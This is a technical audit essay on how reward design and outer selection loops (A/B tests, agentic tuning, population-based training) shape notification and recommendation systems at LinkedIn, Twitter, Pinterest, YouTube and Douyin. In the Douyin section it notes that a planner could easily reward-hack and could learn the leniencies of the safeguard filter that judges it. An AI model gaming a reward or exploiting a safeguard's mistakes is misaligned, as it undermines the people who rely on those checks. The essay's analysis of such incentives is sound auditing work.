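As a countermeasure, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, a competing learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors doing this.

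In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen in learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached about 20%. In every run, swapping also prevented Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

Swapping failed in the news recommender. With population-based training, the audience and its interests changed about as much as they did without swapping. When population-based training wasn't used, swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable there because the copies drift apart, and the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for another.

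On a real platform, context swapping would mean regularly moving users between competing versions of a system. Long A/B tests instead keep each user on one version. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommendation test that did this while engineers refitted the models on a regular schedule, such as daily. Keeping users on one version is necessary to measure long-term effects, but it also lets a version benefit from changes it has caused in its users.

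### Outer loops around production systems

To find a system's real horizon, an auditor also has to look at how the builders chose the version they launched. This selection process most resembles the 2020 experiment if the builders repeatedly score many versions on people whom those versions have already influenced.

| Outer loop | Resemblance to the experiment |
|---|---|
| Repeated A/B tests scored on retention | Close, especially with many automatically generated versions |
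| Automatic tuning on live users | Close if users stay with one version long enough to change |
| Reward weights fitted to long-term goals on old logs | Weaker, since no candidate can change the people in the logs |
| Retraining on the system's own data | Weaker, since no versions compete |

A single A/B test can reverse the effect of a short horizon. In the earlier habit example, a policy with γ = 0 never sends the notification, but always sending would win an A/B test that summed the same reward without discounting and ran for more than about a week.

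The closest published match comes from YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning model that ranks videos on the watch page. Its reward is based on what happens within a session. Agents based on Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the model's architecture, training algorithm and reward. One agent screens the proposals on logged data. Another chooses which ones get live traffic and collects delayed "north star" business metrics, which guide the next round. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers working by hand.

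In one case, the agents tuned four settings of the reward in two weeks using only live results. The new settings raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for that part of the site by 0.21%. The reward still covered a single session, but its settings now depended on how people behaved over the days or weeks of a live test.

Population-based training copies the winner's learned parameters, while YouTube's agents retrain each new configuration and have time for far fewer rounds. But the agents can rewrite the reward, which the outer loop in the 2020 experiment could not. Engineers provide the initial idea and review the final metrics, so they could reject a version that wins for a bad reason if that reason shows up in the metrics. It is not known whether the loop has ever selected a version because that version changed its users.

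Similar loops are spreading, and *RecHarness* (2026) lists several besides YouTube's. The agents in *AgenticRecTune* (2026) repeatedly propose ranking weights and test them on groups of live users. *A/B Agent* (2026) automates tuning between A/B tests in online shopping and reports a 4.829% increase in sales value.

A loop can edit a model's parameters directly and still not closely match the experiment. In *Weight Coding*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model agent edit the parameters of an image search system at Pinterest, trying about 190,000 candidates in its automated searches. The agent scored the candidates on past logs, and engineers decided which ones to test live. A candidate could not improve its score by changing users' behavior, because that behavior had already been recorded. Hou and colleagues mention that live results could guide later rounds, which would bring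 the process closer to the experiment.

Noise also limits what a loop can select for. *AutoLR* (2026) reports that its automated research system sometimes adopted a change because of a lucky result, then used the changed model as the new baseline, which produced apparent progress that nobody could reproduce. A loop can reliably select for gains from changing users slowly only if those gains stand out from such noise.

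Retraining also creates feedback, which researchers study as *performative prediction* (*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, 2022). Users of the simulated news site also changed under ordinary training, which fits the model to whatever users have become. Selection, however, can favor the models that changed users most profitably.

### Long-term value in a short-horizon ranker

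Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, in its July 2026 version, shows how long-term goals can enter a ranker that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The company's earlier rankers predicted immediate actions, such as saving an image. The new ones also predict a "downstream reward" for what the user does afterwards:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

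where r₁, r₂ and so on are the values of the user's next actions, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, up to the end of the session. Pinterest does not disclose γ. Since the label adds up observed actions and includes no later value estimate, it cannot reach past the session at any γ.

The choice of what to reward can extend the horizon further. Pinterest's engineers looked for behavior that predicts when a barely active user will become a regular one. They trained a model on people with at most one active day in each of the previous two weeks to predict who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two, as about 4% were. Saves and deep exploration of related images were among the best predictors. Skimming many topics predicted a lower chance of becoming a regular user, once the engineers adjusted for how much each person had seen. These are correlations, so rewarding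 deep sessions may not make people return. Still, the engineers used a two-week outcome to choose a reward that is measured within a single session.

A separate step combines the predictions into a ranking score. Outside the ranker, an automatic tuning tool called HyperOPT sets the weight of each prediction, and the team chooses weights that improve retention-related metrics without reducing immediate engagement. This tuning closely resembles the 2020 outer loop if the tool compares weights on live users, but less so if it uses old logs.

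Pinterest then uses A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. In one test, rewarding deeper sessions increased the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%. Pinterest has since extended downstream rewards to search, related images and notifications, where weekly active users rose by about 0.11%.

A penalty at Pinterest shows how this loop can correct a reward. The company began to penalize images that people opened and abandoned within a second. The home feed's overall metrics improved, but over a longer period, retention and engagement fell among less active users. The engineers shortened the threshold to half a second for that group and tuned the penalty's weight. After that, the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups. The engineers were fixing a real problem, but they selected the reward by its effect on whether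 people came back, which the ranker's training target doesn't measure.

Pinterest's tests can also run longer than the three or four weeks typical of these experiments. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports one that lasted two months, with about 12 million users in each group. The new model increased return visits to saved images, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day.

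## Auditing notification systems that are rewarded for visits

LinkedIn and Twitter (now X) have both described systems that decide whether to send a notification. LinkedIn's reward counts all visits to the site, whether or not a notification prompted them, while Twitter's counts opened notifications. LinkedIn published its reinforcement learning design in 2022, after rolling it out to all users, and described its successor in 2025. Twitter's design also dates from 2022 and may no longer be in use. X's current description of its system, *Notifications Recommendations*, covers ranking models and filters but mentions no reinforcement learning policy for sending notifications.

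### LinkedIn's 2022 reward

The earlier design appears in Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Each time a notification candidate arrives, the system decides whether to send it. If it holds back a time-sensitive notification, the person never gets it. Less urgent ones can go back into a queue. The reward for each decision is

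r = w₁ × visits + w₂ × predicted click − w₃ × sent

where "visits" is the number of visits to LinkedIn before the next decision, "predicted click" is a separate model's estimate of the chance of a click, and "sent" is 1 for a notification sent and 0 otherwise. LinkedIn does not disclose the weights. In offline tests, policies sent more notifications when the engineers raised the weight on visits, so the visit term favors volume and the penalty restrains it.

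The state includes the number shown on the app's icon, the time of the last visit, and how many notifications the person has received over the past day and week. The discount factor applies to elapsed time rather than to each decision, so the horizon in days is the same for people with many candidate notifications and people with few. The discount factor's value is also undisclosed.

### Conservative Q-learning

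LinkedIn trained the policy on one week of logs from a small share of users. An older system had made most of the decisions in those logs, with some random ones mixed in. On such data, ordinary Q-learning can greatly overestimate the value of actions that the old system rarely took. It then uses those overestimates to estimate the value of earlier decisions, which spreads the error.

Conservative Q-learning adds a correction. For each recorded decision, training does the following:

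1. It computes a target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next decision.
2. It moves the estimated value of the recorded action toward that target.
3. It lowers the estimates for both actions, mostly the higher one, and raises the estimate for the recorded action.

The third step comes from a penalty that training tries to keep small:

log(e^Q(send) + e^Q(drop)) − Q(recorded action)

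Suppose the learner estimates the value of sending at 3 and of dropping at 1. The penalty is 0.13 if the old system sent the notification and 2.13 if it dropped it, so in the second case training pushes the value of sending down. The learner can still rank an action that the old system seldom took above the others, but this takes stronger evidence.

LinkedIn tested the policy with and without this penalty against its best supervised system, which compared predicted visits and clicks with a tuned threshold.

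| Metric | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | No significant change | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |

The extra notifications in the first column look like a learning error rather than exploitation of the reward, because the policy probably earned less reward than the old system. Sessions did not rise, the changes in volume and click rate imply slightly fewer clicks overall, and the sending penalty grew, so this holds however the three parts of the reward were weighted. With the conservative penalty, all three parts seem to have improved.

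The penalty keeps the learner close to decisions the logs cover, but it doesn't change what the reward favors. It can make an unwanted strategy harder for the learner to find if the old system rarely used it, but it helps preserve the strategy if the old system already used it.

### Choosing policies offline

LinkedIn trains many policies with different weights and settings, then uses logs to estimate how each would perform and decide which ones to test live. Prabhakar and colleagues compared these offline estimates with live results for six policies. The correlation was 0.94 for notification volume, 0.90 for sessions, 0.82 for click rate and 0.68 for weekly active users. The estimates were least reliable for weekly active users, the metric closest to lasting engagement, though six policies are too few to measure these differences precisely.

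The evaluation method is a reason to expect this. It reweights each logged outcome by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the recorded action, but it does not correct for how the new policy's earlier decisions would have changed the person by then. A policy that slowly builds habits or wears people out would therefore be scored on people who had been getting notifications under the old policy. That weakens the outer loop at this stage, although the later live test can still select for such effects if they appear during the test.

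### LinkedIn's 2025 decision transformer

*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces Q-learning with decision transformers. At each decision, the system can now send a push notification, update the badge, or do neither. The rewards are again predicted clicks, actual visits between decisions, and a penalty on volume. The penalty is now "adaptive", but the paper does not specify how.

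A *decision transformer* learns from logged sequences to predict which action came next, given the situation and the total reward that followed. In use, the engineers supply a high total as a target, and the model chooses the action that would typically have preceded it. The total covers a fixed look-ahead window of H further decisions:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H

LinkedIn keeps a separate total for each type of reward instead of combining them with fixed weights. The model also learns what range of totals is realistic for a given person and situation. The engineers then chose a target within that range and tuned it for each type of reward. They set these targets at around the 70th percentile, meaning that about 70% of comparable outcomes would be lower.

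This affects two rows of the audit sheet. The first is the weights, because engineers can change the system's priorities by adjusting a target, without retraining. In A/B tests, higher targets for clicks led to higher click rates. Publishing only the reward terms would therefore not show how the system balances visits, clicks and volume.

The second is the horizon. The 2022 design adds an estimated value for the next state, so it can credit a notification with visits that happen long after the logs end. The 2025 design adds up only the rewards observed inside the window. Each training sequence comes from one week of logs, so the window must be shorter than a week, though its exact length is undisclosed.

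The new model may still reproduce strategies with a longer horizon, because its training data came from the conservative Q-learning policy. The best version predicted 96.7% of that policy's logged actions when told the total reward that followed. If the earlier policy had learned to build habits over several weeks, its successor could copy the behavior without being able to discover it. (The high accuracy could also mean that one action, such as not sending, was very common.)

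In one-week tests on 2% of users, the decision transformer increased sessions by 0.72% over the Q-learning system and reduced notifications by 1.68%, with no significant change in click rate. The decision transformer also had a much richer state. The engineers could not get Q-learning to train stably with the additional features, so the tests do not separate the effect of the new method from the effect of the added information.

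### Visits that would have happened anyway

Both LinkedIn designs reward visits unrelated to notifications. This looks like a flaw, since a system could be rewarded for notifying people who were about to visit anyway.

Meta (2022) found that an Instagram notification system that predicted clicks sent many daily digests to very active users, who would have seen the content without them. Engineers then randomly dropped half of the eligible notifications in an experiment and trained a model to estimate how much sending a notification affected whether people were active. By targeting that effect, they sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

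Q-learning similarly compares the value of sending a notification with the value of not sending one. Suppose someone will visit LinkedIn twice before the next decision either way, and a notification adds 0.1 visits on average. Q-learning compares 2.1 visits with 2.0, so the two visits that would have happened anyway cancel out.

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proves that if the reward is the sum of a part that the system's actions can influence and a part that they cannot, any policy that is best for the first part is also best for the total. The part that the actions cannot influence only adds noise, which usually means the learner needs more data. LinkedIn's engineers reduced this noise by replacing observed visits with predicted ones. In a live test, sessions rose by a further 0.35% while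 notification volume fell by 1.44%.

One way the cancellation can fail is if the old system's decisions depended on something missing from the new system's state. If the old system tended to notify people during a job search, and job seekers visit more often, the learner could attribute visits caused by the search to the notifications. Random decisions in the logs reduce this bias, but LinkedIn does not disclose how many there were.

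A notification at noon may also bring forward a visit that would have happened at six. A learner that counts only visits before two o'clock would record an extra visit, but one that also counts evening visits would not. The 2022 design can correct for this through its estimate of later value. The 2025 design counts a visit as a gain when a notification moves it into the look-ahead window from just after the window's end.

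Another problem with the decision transformer is that it never directly compares the average results of sending and not sending a notification. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that such models can choose actions that did well only by luck, even with unlimited data. In its simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while two gambles sometimes give as much but lose on average. A model with a target of 1 still gambles some of the time, because some of the records that ended with 1 were lucky gambles, and its average reward is −0.17.

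The same could happen with notifications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old system sent a notification half the time. When it sent one, 65% of people visited four times and the rest were annoyed and stayed away. When it didn't send one, people always visited three times. The 70th percentile of all outcomes is four visits, and every record with four visits involved sending. A decision transformer with that target would always send, averaging 2.6 visits per person, while never sending would average three.

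Rawat reports a proof that this type of learning finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including nearly predictable outcomes, and people's visits are far from predictable. Ocejo and colleagues acknowledge the lack of guarantees but consider it less important for recommendations, where steady improvement matters more than finding the best policy. Their live results support that view for average sessions over a week, but do not show how often the model sends a notification because of lucky outcomes in the logs.

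### Habits that count as real gains

Even a perfect measure of what notifications cause would not remove the incentive to build a habit. Suppose a month of notifications gets someone used to checking LinkedIn every morning. The person now visits without a notification, so a send-or-drop comparison correctly gives today's notification no credit for the morning visit. But the earlier notifications caused these visits, and a learner with a long enough horizon should give those notifications credit. Dietterich and colleagues' result no longer justifies leaving these visits out of the decision, because they depend on the system's past actions.

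The reward also favors frequent short checks over long visits. LinkedIn starts counting a new session after 30 minutes without activity. If the reward uses the same definition, five one-minute checks spread over a day add five times as much to the visit term as one hour-long visit.

Whether training can find this strategy depends on the state and the horizon. The 2022 design has no fixed end to its horizon, but the features LinkedIn names capture habit only partly, mainly through the time of the last visit. The 2025 design includes past visit rates, which track habit better, but it counts rewards only within its short window. Neither paper gives enough detail to establish how much either system gains from building habits.

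### The badge

In the 2025 design, updating the badge is an action in its own right. In the 2022 design, the badge count is part of the state, and sending notifications can raise it. This creates a short path from decision to reward:

send → higher badge count → visit → reward

LinkedIn has published evidence about the badge, whereas habit is an assumption that an auditor adds to the diagram. In *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate how much a notification changes the chance of a visit within a set time. They find that the badge count strongly predicts visits but is usually a weak predictor of clicks on a notification. Most people respond more to an increase in the count when it is low than when it is high.

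An A/B test in the same paper compared three ways of timing less urgent notifications: sending them immediately, waiting until the badge showed no more than 1, and using the new visit model. Based on the published differences, the badge rule produced about 1.2% more sessions than sending immediately, but a click rate about 1.9% lower. According to the paper, this may not be a desirable experience for users. The rule changed the timing of notifications as well as the badge, so the result does not isolate the effect of the number on the icon. Still, it shows that a rule based on the badge can bring people back more often while making them less likely to click on the notifications they receive.

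Because the 2022 system's state includes the badge count, the system could learn when one more notification is most likely to bring a particular person back. The predicted-click term favors notifications that people want to open, but its weight relative to visits is unknown. In the 2025 design, if a badge update incurs a smaller volume penalty than a push notification, the system has an incentive to use badges where a push would not be worth the penalty.

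### People who turn notifications off

Prabhakar and colleagues list turning off notifications among the responses that matter and mention it as a possible guardrail, but it does not appear in the reward or the published test results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier LinkedIn system that spaced out less urgent notifications and was rewarded only for visits. The paper says designers could include turning notifications off as a negative reward, but the deployed system did not include it.

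Opting out can still lower the system's reward, because someone who turns notifications off no longer clicks on them and may visit less. But the reward reflects only those losses, not the annoyance that led to the decision. If the person keeps visiting as before, the visit term does not change.

Even the visits lost when people opt out may be hard for the system to learn about. Opting out is rare, so one week of logs contains few examples of it and little of what happens afterward. If the logs stop when a person has no more eligible notifications, the training data may not show the loss at all. The papers do not explain how LinkedIn handles those records.

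### Twitter's reward for opened notifications

Twitter's 2022 system earns reward only when someone opens a notification, not when they visit the app independently. It therefore has an incentive to get people to enter through notifications, even if they don't visit any more often. Suppose someone is about to open Twitter and taps a notification instead. The system earns reward for a visit that would have happened anyway, but would have earned nothing without the notification. In this respect Twitter's reward is worse than LinkedIn's, which would count one visit either way, so the notification would add no reward.

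The design also includes something close to a habit. Its model of users, in which opening notifications makes further opens more likely, tracks each person's *streak*, the number of notifications in a row that they have opened or ignored. After three opens, another open makes the streak 4, while ignoring the next notification resets it to −1. If p is the chance that the person opens the current notification, sending is worth

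p × (1 + γ × value after an open) + (1 − p) × γ × value after ignoring it

Not sending a notification leaves the streak unchanged and is worth γ times the value of the current streak. The system therefore gains by creating runs of opened notifications, as its builders say. They interpret a positive streak as a sign that the user trusts Twitter to send relevant content. A streak could also come from enticing messages that disappoint, and the reward treats both kinds of streak alike.

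The direction of this effect was partly a design choice. O'Brien and colleagues constrained the model so that more consecutive opens never lower the predicted chance of the next open, and more ignored notifications never raise it. They did this partly to reduce the influence of noise in the long-streak data.

The user model has no state for someone who has turned notifications off. Repeatedly ignoring notifications lowers the user's chance of opening future ones, but no notification can make the user stop opening them permanently. The policy therefore gives too little weight to annoying someone who is close to opting out. Twitter tracked opt-outs in its A/B test and found no statistically significant change.

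A separate part of Twitter's system set each person's daily notification limit and took opt-outs into account. According to Twitter's *A Hybrid Approach to Personalize Notification Volume*, for some groups of users it chose the limit that maximized expected logins plus a weighted chance that the person would still accept notifications after two months. That weight is undisclosed. The reinforcement learning policy worked within a daily limit, so someone who looked only at the policy's reward would miss this protection. However, the policy's experiments raised the limit for some groups.

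The experiments also show how an outer loop could favor sending more. The two policies that held back the most notifications increased the share opened by more than 14% but reduced daily active users by 0.34% and 0.22%. Sending everything increased daily active users by 0.41% to 0.50%. The setting κ is supposed to represent how much notifications change people's later behavior. If a team chooses κ by its effect on daily active users, κ becomes a way to adjust notification volume, whether or not its value is accurate.

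### Did people get fewer, better notifications?

The designers argue that counting future engagement serves users, because the system then loses reward if people get tired of its messages. LinkedIn's results fit this argument, since both generations of its system sent fewer notifications while sessions rose. In the test of the earlier spacing system, sessions rose by 0.30%, notifications fell by 3.49%, and people unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often.

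These reductions in interruptions are evidence against the idea that rewarding visits must lead to more messages, but they are weaker evidence that the remaining notifications were more relevant. Dropping the notifications that people are least likely to click raises the average click rate even if the others stay the same. Yuan and colleagues attribute the higher click rate and fewer unfollows in the spacing test mainly to lower volume. Unfollows per notification sent fell by only about 0.9%. In the 2025 test, the click rate did not change significantly.

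A system that sends fewer notifications may also be influencing users in ways its designers did not intend. It can get more visits from fewer notifications by choosing moments when people find it hard to resist checking. If it has already built a habit, it may need fewer notifications to maintain the same number of visits. One-week tests are too short to distinguish these possibilities from better service, and the spacing paper says that measuring engagement over, say, a year would be costly.

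Twitter's evidence is more mixed. The paper's preferred policy, with κ = 0.2, sent fewer notifications than the existing rules and slightly increased daily users. But *Is now a good time?*, a conference poster by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues on the same system, includes a "tuned" version that the paper omits, which applied the policy only to the types of user for whom it seemed to work well. This version sent 17.95% more notifications, and the share opened fell by 13.22%. Daily users rose by 2.3%, more than four times the largest increase from sending everything, and the poster does not explain why the gain was so large. The 2.3% figure needs confirmation, but the poster presents this version as a significant improvement, so success by that standard did not require fewer or more relevant messages.

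### Graded findings

| System | Finding | Grade | Assumption or missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, both | Visits earn reward whatever caused them | Stated | None |
| LinkedIn 2022 | Visits that would have happened anyway cancel when the learner compares sending with not sending | Derived | The state includes whatever guided the old system's decisions |
| LinkedIn 2025 | Lucky outcomes can make sending look better than it is | Derived | How often this happens is undetermined |
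| LinkedIn 2022 | Building a habit of checking raises reward | Derived | Notifications build habits, and the extra visits outweigh the penalties; weights and discount factor are missing |
| LinkedIn 2025 | Building a habit raises reward if the visits come within the look-ahead window | Derived | Same assumptions; the length of the window is missing |
| LinkedIn 2022 | Raising the badge count can earn reward by prompting visits | Derived | The link between badges and visits is at least partly causal |
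| LinkedIn 2025 | The system prefers badges because they cost less than push notifications | Undetermined | The volume penalty for each action |
| LinkedIn 2022 | Turning notifications off costs the system only through lost visits and clicks | Derived | The published reward is complete |
| Twitter 2022 | Creating streaks of opened notifications raises reward | Stated | The true size of the effect is undetermined |
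| Twitter 2022 | Getting people to enter through notifications raises reward, even without extra visits | Derived | Some people tap a notification when they would have opened the app anyway |
| Twitter 2022 | The policy ignores the risk that a notification leads someone to opt out | Derived | The separate daily limit may offset this |
| All three | The system builds checking habits in practice | Undetermined | Long randomized tests that measure visits after notification levels are equal again |

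## Auditing systems that control how often messages are sent

Twitter's notification policy worked within a daily limit that a separate system set for each person. Most platforms control message frequency in some way, and this affects what a policy can gain by influencing people. The main types of control are a fixed cap, a planned budget, a penalty for each message, and a system that schedules its own next decision. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, recently replaced a planned budget with the last type.

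### Caps, budgets and prices

A fixed cap is a rule outside the model. In Uber's scheduler, for example, engineers can limit pushes to two a day and require eight hours between them. The cap holds whatever the model learns, but it doesn't affect which messages are sent within the limit.

Advertising platforms have long used similar rules to stop people from seeing the same ad too often. *Soft Frequency Capping for Improved Ad Click Prediction in Yahoo Gemini Native* (2023) describes a learned alternative, in which the model that predicts clicks also receives the number of times a person has seen a campaign's ads that week. If repetition makes a click less likely, the ad's score falls and it appears less often. Yahoo's engineers tested this with and without the hard cap and compared revenue per thousand ad views. A soft cap like this doesn't lower the score of an ad whose repetition irritates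 people without making them click less.

Pinterest replaced its caps on notification frequency with a weekly budget for each person, as described in *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest* (Zhao, 2018). The earlier system waited a number of days before repeating a type of email, with shorter waits for people who clicked often, but it didn't control the weekly total. The new system spreads each person's budget over the week. A model estimates how active a person would be after any given number of notifications, and therefore how much activity one more would add. Pinterest then assigns notifications where they would add the most. Casual users received more notifications than before, and people who had almost stopped using the site received fewer. Push volume fell by 5% and the click rate on pushes rose by 17%. Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, also uses a model to update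 each person's weekly maximum.

A price achieves the same result without a plan for each person. Suppose a platform can send at most 1,000 messages, and message i would add vᵢ visits. The best choice is to send the 1,000 most valuable, which means sending every message with

vᵢ > p

where p is a cutoff that lets exactly 1,000 through. The cutoff works as a price in visits. Yuan and colleagues derive a rule of this form for LinkedIn notifications, with a single threshold for all users. Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Incrementality*, use several prices at once for LinkedIn's marketing messages, one for each platform-wide limit. Their system scores a message as

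v − p₁g₁ − p₂g₂ − …

where v is the message's estimated incremental effect on the goal and g₁, g₂ and so on are its estimated effects on the limited metrics. When a plan would exceed a limit, the solver raises that limit's price. Prices can also come from competition. *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing in Fisher Markets and Paced Auctions* (2024) describes a proposal for Instagram in which types of notification, such as likes and comments, have budgets and act as buyers of the chance to notify someone.

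Requiring each message to add a minimum number of visits controls the total sent, but it doesn't limit how many one person receives. If a message must add more than 0.02 visits to be sent, someone for whom each of 20 messages adds 0.03 visits gets all 20, and someone for whom each adds 0.01 gets none. Wei and colleagues' system therefore needs its separate cap on messages per person.

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, combines caps, quotas and a shared budget in one optimization problem. Dong notes that the problem adds up the effects of messages as if each were independent, so it leaves out fatigue and carry-over from one message to the next. An optimizer like this cannot plan to build a habit, so any incentive to do so has to come from the value estimates it receives or from the outer loop that selects among versions.

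### How Douyin's system schedules itself

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe STEPS, which ByteDance has fully deployed on Douyin, an app with more than a billion users. Douyin previously fixed each person's send times before the day began, using estimates of how people respond to different frequencies and a global budget. STEPS has no such budget. It consists of three models, which its designers call agents:

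1. The *planning agent* chooses how long to wait, up to 24 hours, before the system considers the person again.
2. When that time comes, the *filtering agent*, a small neural network, discards requests that look unpromising.
3. The *execution agent* ranks the available content for the remaining requests and decides whether to send a push. The planning agent then sets the next time.

Events can also start the process, such as when a creator the person follows begins a live stream, so the planner does not control every request. Two fixed rules in the filter block requests for some minutes after a push and after the person has used the app unprompted.

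The planner is a decision transformer, like LinkedIn's 2025 model, so it learns which waiting times preceded high returns in the logs. The execution agent also estimates the value of sending and of not sending, and it learns these estimates in much the same way as Q-learning.

### What the reward counts

Both agents work toward the return

R = Σ (r⁺ − λr⁻)

summed over the remaining decisions in a period, for which the paper gives one day as its example. The positive reward, r⁺, is 1 when the person becomes active and 0 at every other time. The negative reward, r⁻, represents harm to the user, and the only example in the paper is turning off push notifications. The weight λ sets the trade-off between the two.

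During training, λ varies at random between 0 and 1, and the agents receive its value as an input. Engineers can therefore change the balance between activity and revoked permissions in the live system without retraining it, as they can at LinkedIn.

Once a person has been active, STEPS can earn no more positive reward from them that day. Another push can only lower the total reward, so STEPS has no incentive to interrupt people who have already visited or to keep them in the app longer. This is better than LinkedIn's reward, which counts every visit, but it also focuses the system entirely on people who have not yet opened the app.

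Zhang and colleagues found that among people who usually use Douyin a lot but have not opened it that day, the execution agent's approval rate rises further above the comparison level as the day goes on, and the difference peaks in the evening. For people who rarely use the app, the rate falls below that level by evening. Zhang and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that the agent responds to real-time information. But a regular user who has stayed away until evening may have been busy or may have decided to take a day off, and the agent's reward for bringing the person back is the same in both cases.

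Annoying someone lowers the system's return only if the person revokes permission or becomes less likely to open the app that day. Someone can swipe away ten notifications and resent each one without doing either. Facebook's current system measures more than this. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* (2025), it predicts both how likely a push is to make someone turn off notifications and how likely the person is to want that notification, although Meta does not disclose how it weights the two predictions.

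Even revocation may be cheap. If it counts as 1 in r⁻, a λ between 0 and 1 makes losing someone's permission no worse than losing one active day. Take a push that raises the chance of activity today by 2 percentage points and the chance of revocation by 1 point. It is worth

0.02 − 0.01λ

which is positive for every λ in the training range. The person who revokes permission, however, is out of reach of push notifications on every later day as well. A return that covers only one day leaves those losses out. The paper does not give the scale of r⁻, so ByteDance could have made the penalty larger than this.

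With one-day returns, training would also not reveal an incentive to build habits over several days, although live tests scored on active days could still select for it. Zhang and colleagues report that, during the live test, the benefit of their method for training the execution agent kept rising before it leveled off, while the simpler method's benefit jumped at first and then faded to almost nothing. They attribute the difference to better value estimates. Habit formation would also produce a benefit that grows over days, and the published curves are not enough to separate the two explanations.

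### The filter as a safeguard and a training signal

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing fixed budgets and delivery windows creates a risk of abnormal schedules, such as very short gaps between requests. The filter is their main protection against this. It also saves computing power by discarding about 75% of requests before the system ranks content for them, a step that requires a lot of computation.

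The planner's return covers everything from the proposed time to the person's response, and it is zero if a later agent blocks the request. The planner therefore learns to propose times that the filter accepts. After ByteDance introduced the planner, the share of requests that passed the filter rose by 12.3%, and the share that the execution agent approved rose by 2.3%.

The designers attribute the increase in active days mainly to the same computing budget now producing more requests worth delivering. This benign explanation is plausible, because the filter is a compressed copy of the execution agent and should on average recognize good times. A request also earns no reward just for passing the filter, since the person still has to become active.

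A model trained on a safeguard's verdicts can also learn the safeguard's mistakes. The pass rate would rise if the planner proposed better times, but also if it found situations in which the filter is too lenient. To distinguish between these, an auditor would need to check a sample of accepted requests again, using a measure that was not used to train the planner.

The two fixed rules are harder to exploit because they don't depend on predictions, but they are loose. Their thresholds are only minutes long, and a ten-minute block after each push, for example, would still allow more than 140 pushes a day. Engineers chose how strict to make the learned part by comparing computing savings with lost active days. Increasing the average gap between requests by up to 20 minutes saved more computing with little loss of active days, but active days dropped sharply when the gap reached an hour. The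 comparison left out revocations, so the filter's threshold mostly reflects a balance between computing savings and activity.

Giving blocked requests a return of zero may also credit the planner for visits that would have happened without a push. Suppose someone is going to open Douyin at eight o'clock regardless. If the planner proposes 7:50 and a push goes out, the return is 1. If the filter blocks the request, the return is 0, even though the person still opens the app at eight. This assumes that the return is zero whatever the person does later, which the paper implies but does not state. The execution agent can cancel out visits that would have happened anyway by comparing sending with not sending, but the planner makes no such comparison.

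ByteDance tried giving the planner a value estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that this could produce better peak performance, but that it was harder to tune and could easily lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its measured reward without achieving the intended result. Many other things happen between a proposed time and a person's response, which makes the planner's data noisy, so they kept the simpler method for the planner.

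The simpler planner still responds to its target return. With a target of 0, it plans gaps about 1.8 times as long as with a target of 1, close to the ratio in the training logs. It has learned that short gaps and activity go together. The logs could show this pattern because pushes bring people back, or because the people who use Douyin most also trigger the most pushes.

### The 14-day test

ByteDance compared STEPS with Douyin's old planned-budget system in a 14-day test on randomly assigned devices. STEPS increased active days by 0.2843%, reduced the number of people who revoked push permission by 1.9089%, and reduced computing use by 79.42%. A fixed-interval system modeled on LinkedIn's 2025 design did slightly worse than the old system on all three measures.

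Zhang and colleagues also report a separate contribution for each agent. They attribute 0.1808 percentage points of the rise in active days to the planner and 0.1035 to the execution agent, which add up to exactly the total of 0.2843%. The contributions to revocations and computing use also add up exactly to their totals. Separate live tests would rarely agree so closely, so the headline figures may be sums of results from successive tests instead of results from one comparison between the complete system and the old one.

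The number of pushes per person changed as well. The paper credits this to the way the execution agent learns its value estimates:

| Pushes per day | Change in the share of users |
|---|---|
| None | −4.06% |
| 1 to 20 | +20.31% |
| 21 to 30 | −6.87% |
| More than 30 | −9.30% |

Having fewer people at the top of the range is a real improvement, and the changes in spacing support that conclusion. After ByteDance introduced the planner, the share of gaps between pushes that lasted under 20 minutes fell by 35.93%, and the median gap grew by 25.6%.

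The second row is less clear because the designers call anything from 1 to 20 pushes a day "moderate", so somebody who goes from one push to 20 stays in that group. Some of the group's growth came from people who used to get no pushes. The paper does not report the total number of pushes sent, which could have risen or fallen given the figures in the table.

If the four groups include everybody, we can still infer the moderate group's size before the change, because its growth must equal the shrinkage of the other three. That group must have been between about 17% and 31% of users, so most people were getting either no pushes or more than 20 a day.

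Fewer revocations suggest that people found the new schedule less tiring. But revocation is the harm that the reward penalizes, so an independent measure, such as a survey, would be better evidence of changes in other kinds of annoyance.

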